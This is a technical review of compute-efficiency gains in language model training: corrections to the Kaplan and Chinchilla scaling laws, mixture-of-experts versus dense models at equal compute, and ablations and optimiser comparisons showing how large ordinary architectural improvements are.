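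Learning-rate decay mattered little, and the value in the last row reaches 0.50 without it. The starting value is closer to 0.88 than to 0.73 because OpenAI measured 0.88 before a correction for batch size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to OpenAI's exclusion of the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large part of a small model. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes OpenAI had studied. When they left out the vocabulary parameters, as OpenAI had, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary parameters.

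Porian's three-part explanation is more convincing because Porian's experiments used about as much compute as OpenAI's, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. Pearce and Song also tried to explain 0.73, a figure that already included OpenAI's batch-size correction. Still, both papers trace the error to features that distort results for small models and fade in large ones. OpenAI's line was therefore too steep, and the error grew as developers extended it to compute budgets thousands of times larger.

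### Deriving the gain

Gundlach and colleagues treat Hoffmann's formula as the truth and ask what a developer loses by following the 2020 rule. The formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

In their version of the 2020 rule,

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

With the best split instead, minimising L for a given C leads to

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

At 10²³ FLOP, the 2020 rule calls for 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The limited number of parameters adds 0.056 to the loss and the limited amount of text adds 0.371, bringing the total loss to 2.117. With the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, a developer could reach the same loss with 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, by training a model of about 6 billion parameters on 385 billion tokens. The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute, 7.3.

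The same steps give a gain of 1.9 at 10²¹ FLOP and 46 at 10²⁵. The two rules agree at a little under 10¹⁹ FLOP, within the range of OpenAI's experiments, so the gain there is one. Above that point, the gain grows because the error in the split grows. At very large budgets, nearly all the reducible loss comes from the shortage of text, and it falls with an exponent of 0.076 instead of 0.154. Once a developer has adopted the right split, reallocating the budget offers no further gain at any scale.

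Gundlach's figure of 3.7 applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their 2023 budget. GPT-3 had already used over 20 times as much in 2020, and the same calculation gives 11 at that budget. As with the LSTM, the gain also depends on which recipe's budget the calculation starts from. These figures start from the older recipe's budget, and starting from the newer one's raises the gain at 10²³ FLOP from 7.3 to about 26.

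### How much depends on the constants

Gundlach and colleagues took their constants from the 2022 paper, whose fit was faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of Hoffmann's runs from a graph, by reading each run's loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the formula. The published constants fitted these data badly and implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, which their other two methods supported.

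Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann's team had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as the team later confirmed. The early stop explains why they reported an impossibly precise exponent, between 0.454 and 0.455. By Besiroglu's estimate, that precision would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new fit is

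L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

and implies about 20 tokens per parameter. A later refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) used 217 of the runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP, and found a still larger data exponent of 0.459. A larger data exponent means that the loss from a shortage of text shrinks faster, so the 2020 rule does less damage. The table repeats Gundlach's calculation with each set of constants.

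| Compute (FLOP) | Model and text under the 2020 rule | Gain, 2022 constants | Gain, Besiroglu's refit | Gain, 2026 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 10²³ | 222 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion parameters, 259 billion tokens | 46 | 17 | 8 |

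Rounding alone accounts for much of the difference. Restoring only the missing digits lowers the gain from the 2022 constants at 10²³ FLOP from 7.3 to 5.6. Besiroglu's refit is the best basis for an estimate because it fits the data better than the original and agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods. It lowers the 2023 gain from 3.7 to 2.4. Gundlach's overall total of 3,360 would stay the same, but the transformer would account for more of it, because Gundlach et al. obtained the "Kaplan" transformer's performance by subtracting this gain from a well-scaled transformer's performance.

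The shape of the formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative with roughly half the prediction error of Hoffmann's formula within the range of one large set of runs. The two formulas were about equally accurate far outside that range, which is where a calculation for 10²⁵ FLOP falls.

The gain also depends on which compute figure goes into the 2020 rule. OpenAI stated the rule in terms of the compute a run would need with very small batches, which is half the actual compute at the recommended batch size. Gundlach and colleagues use the actual compute. Hoffmann's team seem to have halved it first, since they give 4.68 billion parameters as the 2020 recommendation at 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 7.7 billion in the table. With Besiroglu's constants, halving the compute reduces the gain from 3.9 to 2.2 at 10²³ FLOP and from 17 to 7.7 at 10²⁵.

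In the preprint behind Epoch AI's figure of 8 to 16 months of progress, Ho and colleagues calculate only a fourfold gain at the scale of Google's PaLM, where Gundlach's formula gives a 26-fold gain. They used Hoffmann's formula only for the newer recipe's loss, and took the older recipe's loss from OpenAI's own formula for N and D. Minimising OpenAI's formula makes model size grow only as about C^0.56, so this version of the older recipe is much less extreme than the published rule. The two formulas also describe different collections of text, which makes their losses harder to compare.

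### What developers did before 2022

All these calculations assume that developers followed the 2020 rule, though they seem to have followed it only loosely. Porian and colleagues write that it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But for GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives 310 to 510 billion parameters, depending on how it is read, and OpenAI chose 175 billion. The 2020 paper itself notes that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is optimal under the rule, because of hardware constraints. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is unclear for many models.

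What many developers did was keep the text at around 300 billion tokens and spend additional compute on size. The actual sizes of these models permit a more realistic estimate, which compares each model's compute with what the best split would need for the same predicted loss:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Gain, 2022 constants | Gain, Besiroglu's refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
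| Gopher | 280 billion | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

These gains are much smaller than the rule implies if taken literally. For GPT-3's budget, it gives a gain of 11 with the 2022 constants and 5.5 with the refit.

They also help explain an informal disagreement. The online essay *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* guessed that Chinchilla was worth a factor of at least four. A commenter used the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula and replied that the gain was only about 1.6 to 2 for the models of the day. The refit gives the same range for GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM. The uncorrected constants give a value close to four for Gopher. The most defensible estimate is that developers of the largest models gained a factor of about two by changing their practice in 2022, though three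 is plausible for the most lopsided model.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the 2020 rule as the one setting of the transformer that researchers had badly wrong, and suggests two reasons why the correction took until 2022: the error did not matter much until training runs became huge, and exposing it required many expensive runs. The calculated gain of about 1.5 at 10²¹ FLOP supports the first reason, since a saving of that size was easy to overlook.

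### Training past the optimum

Developers now deliberately train on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that minimize training loss for a fixed training budget, to get a small model that is cheap to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In Epoch AI's data on open models from June 2024, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was trained on 26 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was trained on 96.

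Training on more tokens per parameter than the optimum loses some of the gain. By Besiroglu's formula, Qwen2-72B used about 1.3 times as much training compute as the best split would have needed for the same loss. At 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the optimum, the factor is 1.6, and at 600 it is 2.6. A rule of thumb in the essay *On AI Scaling* gives slightly higher factors, about two at ten times the optimum and three at 30 times. A developer who trains on 200 tokens per parameter therefore wastes about the same share of training compute as OpenAI did by training GPT-3 on too few.

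At 200 tokens per parameter, a developer uses about 60% more training compute than at the optimum but reaches the same loss with a model only 40% as large. The smaller model needs about 60% less compute for each token it processes, so if many people use it, the savings soon exceed the extra training compute. GPT-3's imbalance, by contrast, made the model more expensive both to train and to run. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, was also about four times cheaper per token to run, but compute-equivalent gain leaves out this saving. Any study that tracks only training compute will count today's small, heavily trained models as less efficient than they could be, even when their developers have minimised the total cost of training and use.

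## Mixture-of-experts and dense models compared at equal compute

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can add parameters to a dense model only by training it on less text. Mixture-of-experts models loosen that constraint. Estimates of their compute-equivalent gain over dense models range from about 1.4x to 20x, and researchers disagree about whether the gain grows with scale. Much of the spread arises because the studies hold different quantities equal, but the highest estimate also depends on a long extrapolation from training runs with little tuning.

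### Experts and the router

After attention, each block of a transformer passes every token through a small feed-forward network. These networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each one with a set of separate networks, the experts. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe what happens to a token:

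1. A router, which is a small set of learned weights, gives every expert a score for that token.
2. The model sends the token's vector to the few experts with the highest scores.
3. Each chosen expert processes the vector.
4. The model multiplies the experts' outputs by weights from the router and adds them up.

A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only the ones used to process a given token. If the model sends each token to four of 128 experts, the token uses about 3% of the experts. It uses a larger share of the model's total parameters, because attention and the other shared parts run for every token.

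A dense block with a width of 1,000 and a feed-forward network four times as wide has 4 million parameters in attention and 8 million in the feed-forward network. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 72 million in total. Replacing the feed-forward network with 64 experts of the same size, and using one per token, gives the block 516 million parameters, 43 times as many, but still only 12 million active ones. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) counts 14 operations per token for each of the router's weights, which adds 0.9 million operations, or about 1%.

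A developer can also cut each expert into smaller ones and activate proportionally more of them, which researchers call granularity. Cutting the 64 experts into 16 pieces each gives 1,024 small experts, and each token uses 16 of them. The active parameters stay the same and the router has far more combinations to choose from. However, routing now adds 14 million operations, or 20%.

Routers tend to favour some experts, which overloads the devices that hold them and leaves other experts with too little training. Many developers add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but Tao and colleagues found that a router can learn to lower its penalty while the imbalance grows, which they call "Token Gerrymandering". *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) relies mainly on a bias for each expert, which the training program adjusts after every step to steer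 tokens towards neglected experts. Krajewski and colleagues let the experts choose tokens instead, so that all have equal loads.

### From 1991 to the open models of 2024 to 2026

Sanderson and colleagues trace the mixture-of-experts idea to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues. The modern form dates from 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, when Noam Shazeer and colleagues placed a layer of sparsely used experts between the layers of an LSTM. The Switch Transformer of 2021 simplified routing by sending each token to a single expert.

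Developers of leading open models adopted the method only later. Mixtral appeared in December 2023, DeepSeekMoE in early 2024, DeepSeek-V3 at the end of 2024 and Kimi K2 in 2025. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* that many widely used open models, including LLaMA and Qwen, were still dense. By late 2026 the Allen Institute for AI had rebuilt its Olmo training software, originally designed for dense networks, to handle mixture-of-experts models with over a trillion parameters. Sanderson and colleagues attribute the delay largely to engineering, because developers first needed efficient ways to spread many experts across many chips.

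### The first estimates

According to Sanderson and colleagues, the Switch Transformer trained about seven times faster than a dense model with the same number of operations per token. In one such comparison, the Switch model had 7 billion parameters in total and the dense model had 200 million. Comparing the models this way can overstate the gain, because it measures how much longer the small dense model must train to match the Switch model, whereas a developer with more compute would also enlarge the dense model.

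In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues published the first scaling law for such models. Krajewski and colleagues give it in a form equivalent to

L = K × N^−a × E^−(b + c log N)

Here K, a, b and c are constants, N is the model's size without the extra experts, and E is the factor by which experts multiply the feed-forward parameters. The fitted c is negative, so extra experts help less as the model grows, and eventually not at all. The law predicted that dense models would outperform mixture-of-experts models above about a trillion parameters.

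Later comparisons of finished models were less controlled. DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion parameters, matched the dense LLaMA2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold efficiency gain. DeepSeek-V3 used an eleventh of the GPU hours of Llama 3.1 405B for similar or better performance, but Sanderson and colleagues warn that the two models also differed in hardware and many other methods.

### Equal total parameters

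The hardest test for mixture-of-experts models comes from Li and colleagues, who compared them with dense models at the same total parameters as well as the same compute. This removes the advantage mixture-of-experts models usually get from extra parameters. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, and carefully chose the shape, learning rate and batch size for both kinds.

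The best mixture-of-experts models activated about 20% of their parameters. At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, such a model's error was 0.0064 bits per character lower than that of a dense model with equal compute, and 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense runs gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. At 7 billion parameters, the mixture-of-experts model did better on average in every test category than a dense model with 1.9 times the compute, so the gain measured by those tests was larger.

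With total parameters fixed, a sparser model has fewer active parameters, and the 2-billion-parameter models with less than about 15% active performed worse than the dense one. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that a very small mixture-of-experts model overtook a dense model with equal operations after about 10,000 training steps. It performed worse than a dense model with equal total parameters, but that model did 93 times as much computation in its feed-forward layers.

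Li's result is the relevant one for a developer short of memory. For measuring savings in training compute, a fairer comparison lets the total number of parameters vary, and the gains are then larger.

### Equal compute, with total parameters free

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, made the most careful comparison of this kind. The team, at Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and text, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. They then varied one feature of the experts at a time, with budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and fitted a formula for the gain:

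gain = (A + 0.0163)^−x

x = 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 1.23 + 0.117g − 0.0167g²

A is the share of experts that are active, C is the training compute, and g is the base-2 logarithm of granularity. Tian and colleagues define granularity as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width. They do not state the bases of their logarithms, but the bases used here reproduce their published figures. The table applies the formula to three designs.

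| Experts active | Granularity | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ | Gain at 10²² | Gain at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 7.8% | 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 12 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 11.5 |

The last two columns are extrapolations. Sparsity affects the gain most. At 10²² FLOP, the formula gives a gain of 2 for a model that uses a quarter of its experts and more than 7 for one that uses about a thirtieth. Granularity has a smaller effect. Raising it from 2 to 12 increases the gain from 3.3 to 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOP with 3.1% of experts active.

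To check the sevenfold figure, the team trained a pilot model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Training the pilot took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the dense model took 3.7 × 10²², about seven times as much. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01. The pilot averaged 45.5 on a broad set of tests, compared with 44.0 for the dense model, but did much worse on one set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0).

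That ratio somewhat overstates the pilot's advantage, because the dense model was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, far more than was optimal for its compute. By the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues from the last section, a larger dense model trained on less text could have reached the same loss with about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, which lowers the gain to around five. The pilot may also have been trained on too many tokens for its size, in which case the gain would be higher than five if both models were optimally balanced. A gain of five to seven is therefore a reasonable estimate from this one pair of runs.

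### The twentyfold estimate

Krajewski and colleagues report that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that the gain passes 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. They trained over 100 mixture-of-experts models, with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, and a smaller set of dense ones. Their formula adds granularity G to the usual terms for model size and data:

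L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

N is the total number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The dense models have a separate formula, with exponents of 0.126 and 0.127.

Krajewski's headline figure of 20 and Tian's of seven apply at different scales, and the gap is wider at the same scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, where Krajewski's figure applies, Tian's formula gives 4.5 for its sparse design. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to Krajewski's team using a sparser model (one expert in 64 active, against one in 32), defining granularity differently and not tuning the training settings at each scale.

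Sparsity and granularity explain little of the gap, since putting Krajewski's values into Tian's formula raises the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP only to about 5.5. Tuning looks more important. Krajewski's team used a maximum learning rate of 0.0002 for every model, while Tian's rule for mixture-of-experts models recommends about 0.0014 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with almost the same batch size. Tian and colleagues also found that at large budgets dense models do best with slightly higher learning rates than mixture-of-experts models, so a rate that was too low for both may have hurt the dense models more.

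Krajewski's estimates are also doubtful because they rely on extrapolation. The largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, but a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP requires predicting the loss of a dense model trained with 2 × 10²¹, a hundred times the largest dense run. Krajewski's fit gives an irreducible loss of only 0.47, whereas Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.9 for the same collection of web text and the same tokenizer. At 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Krajewski's formula predicts a loss of 1.50, which is below every estimate of irreducible loss that Gundlach and colleagues list, so the gain of 40 assumes losses that probably no model can reach. The twentyfold figure is best treated as an upper limit, and Tian's as the better estimate for a sparse, well-tuned model.

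All three equal-compute studies found that experts smaller than a standard feed-forward network worked better, but they also disagree about how small experts should be. Under Krajewski's formula, smaller experts are always better before the compute used for routing is counted. Tian's team found an optimum at a granularity of around 12, where higher values mean smaller experts. This is equivalent to 24 by Krajewski's definition. They also warned that poor load balancing shifts the optimum towards larger experts. In the runs by Sarkar and colleagues, the improvement stopped at a granularity between four and eight.

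### Does the gain grow with compute?

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain in their reconstruction of progress up to 2023. They ran no experiments on it and instead drew the figure from the literature: a vision study that found slightly less than a twofold gain, a comparison at equal compute that found substantially less, and Li's result. They set aside OLMoE, a 2024 open model, because its developers reported a larger gain without a controlled comparison at equal compute. Li's result is not well suited to this purpose because it holds total parameters equal, which leaves out much of the benefit of using experts. Still, a twofold gain is close to what Tian's formula gives for a model that activates a quarter of its experts.

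Forethought's essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites the sevenfold and twentyfold figures and argues that the gain depends strongly on scale and is probably above two. Tian's experiments support this up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In the formula, the gain of the sparsest design in the table rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. If a field's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain therefore rises by about 15% a year without any new ideas. Krajewski's figures imply a slower rise of about 15% per tenfold increase in compute.

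A convincing explanation for Clark's opposite result is that Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is 0.13 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 or so that DeepMind recommended later the same year. Krajewski and colleagues argue that dense models win when both kinds are badly undertrained, and that the gap widens in favour of mixture-of-experts models when each gets enough text. Tian's results support this. At 10²² FLOP, their best mixture-of-experts model is trained on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense one, and in the trillion-token test the dense model learned faster at first, but the mixture-of-experts pilot caught up. Fixing the amount of text therefore puts mixture-of-experts models at a growing disadvantage.

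It is less certain that the gain keeps growing at much larger scales. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. Within the range they tested, sparser models had a lower loss at any fixed amount of compute. But their formula includes a penalty for sparsity that adding parameters or training text does not remove. With their constants and a granularity of four, a model with half its parameters active needs 4.1 times as much compute as one with 5% active to reach the same loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 3.7 times as much at 10²¹. If the formula is extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOP, the ratio falls to about 2.3.

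This is weak evidence that the gain shrinks as compute grows. Sarkar's comparison has no dense model, the small decline between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP is within the formula's error, and the team warn that their data determine most of the constants only in combination. The result does show how much the estimated trend depends on the form of the formula. Tian and colleagues fitted loss curves with no irreducible term and assumed that the gain follows a power of compute, so their formula can hardly predict that its growth levels off. Theory does not settle the matter either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constants of a scaling law and not its exponents, which would make the gain the same at every scale.

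The efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts probably grows slowly with compute between 10¹⁸ and a few times 10²⁰ FLOP, when the design is fixed and there is enough training text. Nobody has trained matched dense and mixture-of-experts models with frontier levels of compute to test whether the growth continues. In practice, part of the gain may also come from developers choosing sparser designs as they scale up, which is a change of method rather than an effect of compute alone.

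### Memory, communication and data

Inactive parameters take up memory on real hardware but add nothing to the operation count, so counting only operations favours adding more experts. The Ant Group pilot needed a seventh of the dense model's compute but had almost three times as many parameters to store. Tao and colleagues point out that synchronising and updating parameters also takes more work as the total number of parameters grows. In their early tests, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed.

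Communication is the other large overhead. When experts sit on different chips, every block has to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and collect the results. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training AI models, cites a measurement in which communication took 32% of training time, and cases in which chips ran at less than 10% of their peak speed. It multiplies the compute of mixture-of-experts models by 1.5 to allow for such overheads. The same correction would reduce the gains above from 7 to 4.7 and from 2 to 1.3, and would eliminate a gain of 1.4. The right factor varies widely with the software and the cluster.

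Sarkar and colleagues accounted for these overheads when choosing a model. With 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and no other limit, the best model under their formula leaves 98.5% of parameters inactive, the sparsest setting their data covered. A model that sparse would use the chips too inefficiently to finish training in five days on four eight-GPU servers. Models with more than 96% of parameters inactive could not finish in that time, and the best feasible design reached a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model could. The team then trained models with up to 250 billion parameters and confirmed that designs rank differently when the limit is hardware time instead of operations.

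Mixture-of-experts models also need more text than dense models trained with the same compute. In Li's 2-billion-parameter comparison, the best one was trained on 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model. To equalise the data as well, the team trained mixture-of-experts models on the dense model's text several times over. Validation error rose only slightly and stayed below the dense model's, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. Two passes did little harm, but more than two consistently made the 7-billion-parameter models worse.

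## Ablations and year-by-year recipes: the size of ordinary improvements

Between the famous innovations, developers made many smaller changes, such as to how a network normalises its signals, how it represents word order and which text it learns from. A tenfold gain counts as a step only if the background rate of these ordinary improvements is low. Estimates from small-scale experiments are roughly 1.2-fold a year for model design, with better data adding more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a much higher figure, but nobody outside the company can check its basis.

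### Reverting one component at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component of a model to see what that component contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older or alternative part at a time, and tuned the learning rate for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run took only about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

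| Change | What the newer part does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block, not after | Rescales signals on their way into a block and leaves a direct path around it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | Gives every parameter its own step size | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positions | Rotates queries and keys so that attention depends on the distance between tokens | 1.44 |
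| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Lets one set of signals control how much of another passes through | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Rescales signals without first subtracting their average | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Lowers the learning rate along a different curve | under 1.05 |

No change doubles efficiency, and some of the larger figures are uncertain. The gap between AdamW and SGD depends heavily on settings such as batch size. Estimates of the gain from rotary position embeddings range from 1.1 to 1.7 times, and Gundlach's team expect it to vary with passage length.

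### Why the gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the changes combine by training a "Retro" transformer that used the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but they found it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

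The second result is not independent evidence, because its prediction of 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by a gain of about six for the move from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. Both predictions are therefore too high by the same factor of about 2.7. That factor also depends on how the gains are measured. The measured gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from scaling curves fitted through many models. Individual training curves give gains of 2.7 and 5.9 instead, which makes the prediction of 3.55 only 1.3 times too high. The combined gain is still less than the product of the separate gains, but perhaps not by much.

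Reverting one part of a network at a time overstates each part's contribution when the parts work better together. Suppose a modern network needs one unit of compute and an old one needs two, but a network with one modern part and one old part also needs two because the parts work badly together. Reverting either part doubles the compute, which suggests that the two parts together save a factor of four, when they actually save a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T. A real example is the optimiser Adam, which helps transformers, although the best LSTMs mostly used others.

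Separate ablations can also understate what two parts are worth together. If both parts solve the same problem, removing either one reduces performance only slightly because the other still solves it. Measuring the value of a whole recipe therefore requires training the complete old and new recipes, since it can't be calculated from a list of separate results.

### Adding components at two model sizes

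Sanderson and colleagues instead added components to a plain model. They used nanoGPT, a small open version of OpenAI's GPT-2, at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each addition, they counted how many training steps the model needed to match the plain model's loss at 50,000 steps.

| Addition | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
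| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Here the gains nearly multiply. Multiplying the gains in the first three rows gives 3.65 and 1.92, about 5% above the measured totals. Adding parts to a plain model may avoid the mismatches that come from putting an old part into a modern model.

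Sanderson and colleagues class the first three components as compute-independent, and multi-query attention, sparse attention, the transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing one set of keys and values across a layer, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Both made the smaller model worse and had almost no effect on the larger one, which fits the classification. But the combined gain from the "independent" components fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it was not constant even across this narrow range of small models.

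The measurements are also noisy. FlashAttention reorganises the calculation to use a chip's memory better without changing the attention mechanism, so its 6% gain in the smaller model is probably chance. Its real benefit is speed, and it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. The two gains just below one should be at least one by the study's own definition, because both larger models finished with a lower loss than the plain one. All the runs stopped after about a twelfth of the steps in full training.

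The study takes its larger estimates, such as 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, from published results, which its own tests did not reproduce at these sizes. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, suggests as a rough impression that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. This figure depends mostly on the estimate for the transformer.

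### Published improvements that fail to transfer

Researchers have proposed far more changes to the transformer than developers use. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 of them and found that most made no meaningful difference. The researchers rebuilt the changes in one codebase at Google, kept the training settings fixed, and compared each version with a standard 223-million-parameter transformer on text prediction, translation and several other language tasks.

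Some of the modifications that helped were small changes, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Others added parameters, as mixture-of-experts does, or made the model slower. Several came from the codebase the team used for the tests, which suggests that an improvement can depend on details of the surrounding software. Implementation errors are unlikely to explain the failures, since the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code and all six who replied approved it. Lack of tuning is a more serious possibility, so the team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, but 23 still did worse than the standard model.

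Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 modifications, most of them newer, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They first trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications had a higher average score across 12 tests, by more than this variation would normally explain. But 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success, and only two modifications remained after a correction for this. One, Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to zero, raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points. Training with the other, HybridNorm, failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

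Zhao's results are slightly more favorable than the paper's title suggests. At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising modifications that completed training beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the team trained the standard model only once at that size, so one unlucky run could have made all seven look good. They also did no tuning for individual modifications, and two of the designs that performed poorly had reportedly helped in much larger mixture-of-experts models.

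The measured effect of a change also depends on the metric. Computing attention weights with the sigmoid, a simpler function than the usual one, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score from 48% to 32%.

### Optimisers and the cost of a badly tuned baseline

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in response to its errors. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models, and many papers claim that other optimisers train them 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned every optimiser separately, including AdamW.

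Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from poorly tuned baselines. Several papers had compared their optimiser with AdamW at the settings used for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast in a model with about 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast, and the best were only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues measure speed in training tokens, not FLOP, and the best alternatives need up to 10% more computation per step, which could cancel most of the gain at the largest size.

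The best alternatives to AdamW, such as Muon, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage of these optimisers fades as models grow. They worked out how two settings, the learning rate and weight decay, should change with model size. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, a slightly wrong setting can hide the whole gain.

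*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also finds a lasting advantage for Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as a new variant. The fitted scaling exponents were almost the same for all three, so the gains stayed about the same across the scales tested. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon, which suggests that it is worth using at large scale but doesn't show how large the gain is.

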